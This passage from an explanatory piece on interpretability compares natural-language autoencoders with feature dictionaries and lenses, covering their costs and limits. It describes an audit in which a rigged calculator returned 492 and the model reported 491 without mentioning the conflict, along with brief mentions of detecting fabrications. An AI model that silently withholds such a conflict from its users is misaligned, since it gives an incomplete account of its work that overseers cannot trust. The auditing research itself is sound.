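Because features are stable units, a team can measure how often the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active across a million conversations and repeat the measurement next month. With an NLA, the team would need another model to decide which descriptions mean the same thing, because two descriptions of the same activation may use different words. This would also take far more compute, since describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of text. Bazzani and Mossing reduced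 the number of descriptions by averaging activations over longer spans. Averaging helped reveal fabrications that spanned many tokens, but made it harder to recover a secret word that was clearest at one token.

Text has its biggest advantage over a list of features when the relation between concepts matters. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" could activate the same features for both people, lending and books, but a text description can specify who lent the book. The lens has the same limitation as a feature list, and it also splits words that take several tokens, so "blackmail" may appear only as "black". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues are working on versions for longer words and phrases. One version trains a verbaliser with a fixed reconstructor, which should make the two less likely to converge on invented details, but it explained only 31% of the variance in rescaled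 activations from Haiku 4.5.

An NLA can also suggest an explanation for researchers to test with a dictionary. In one audit, they rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original question, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.
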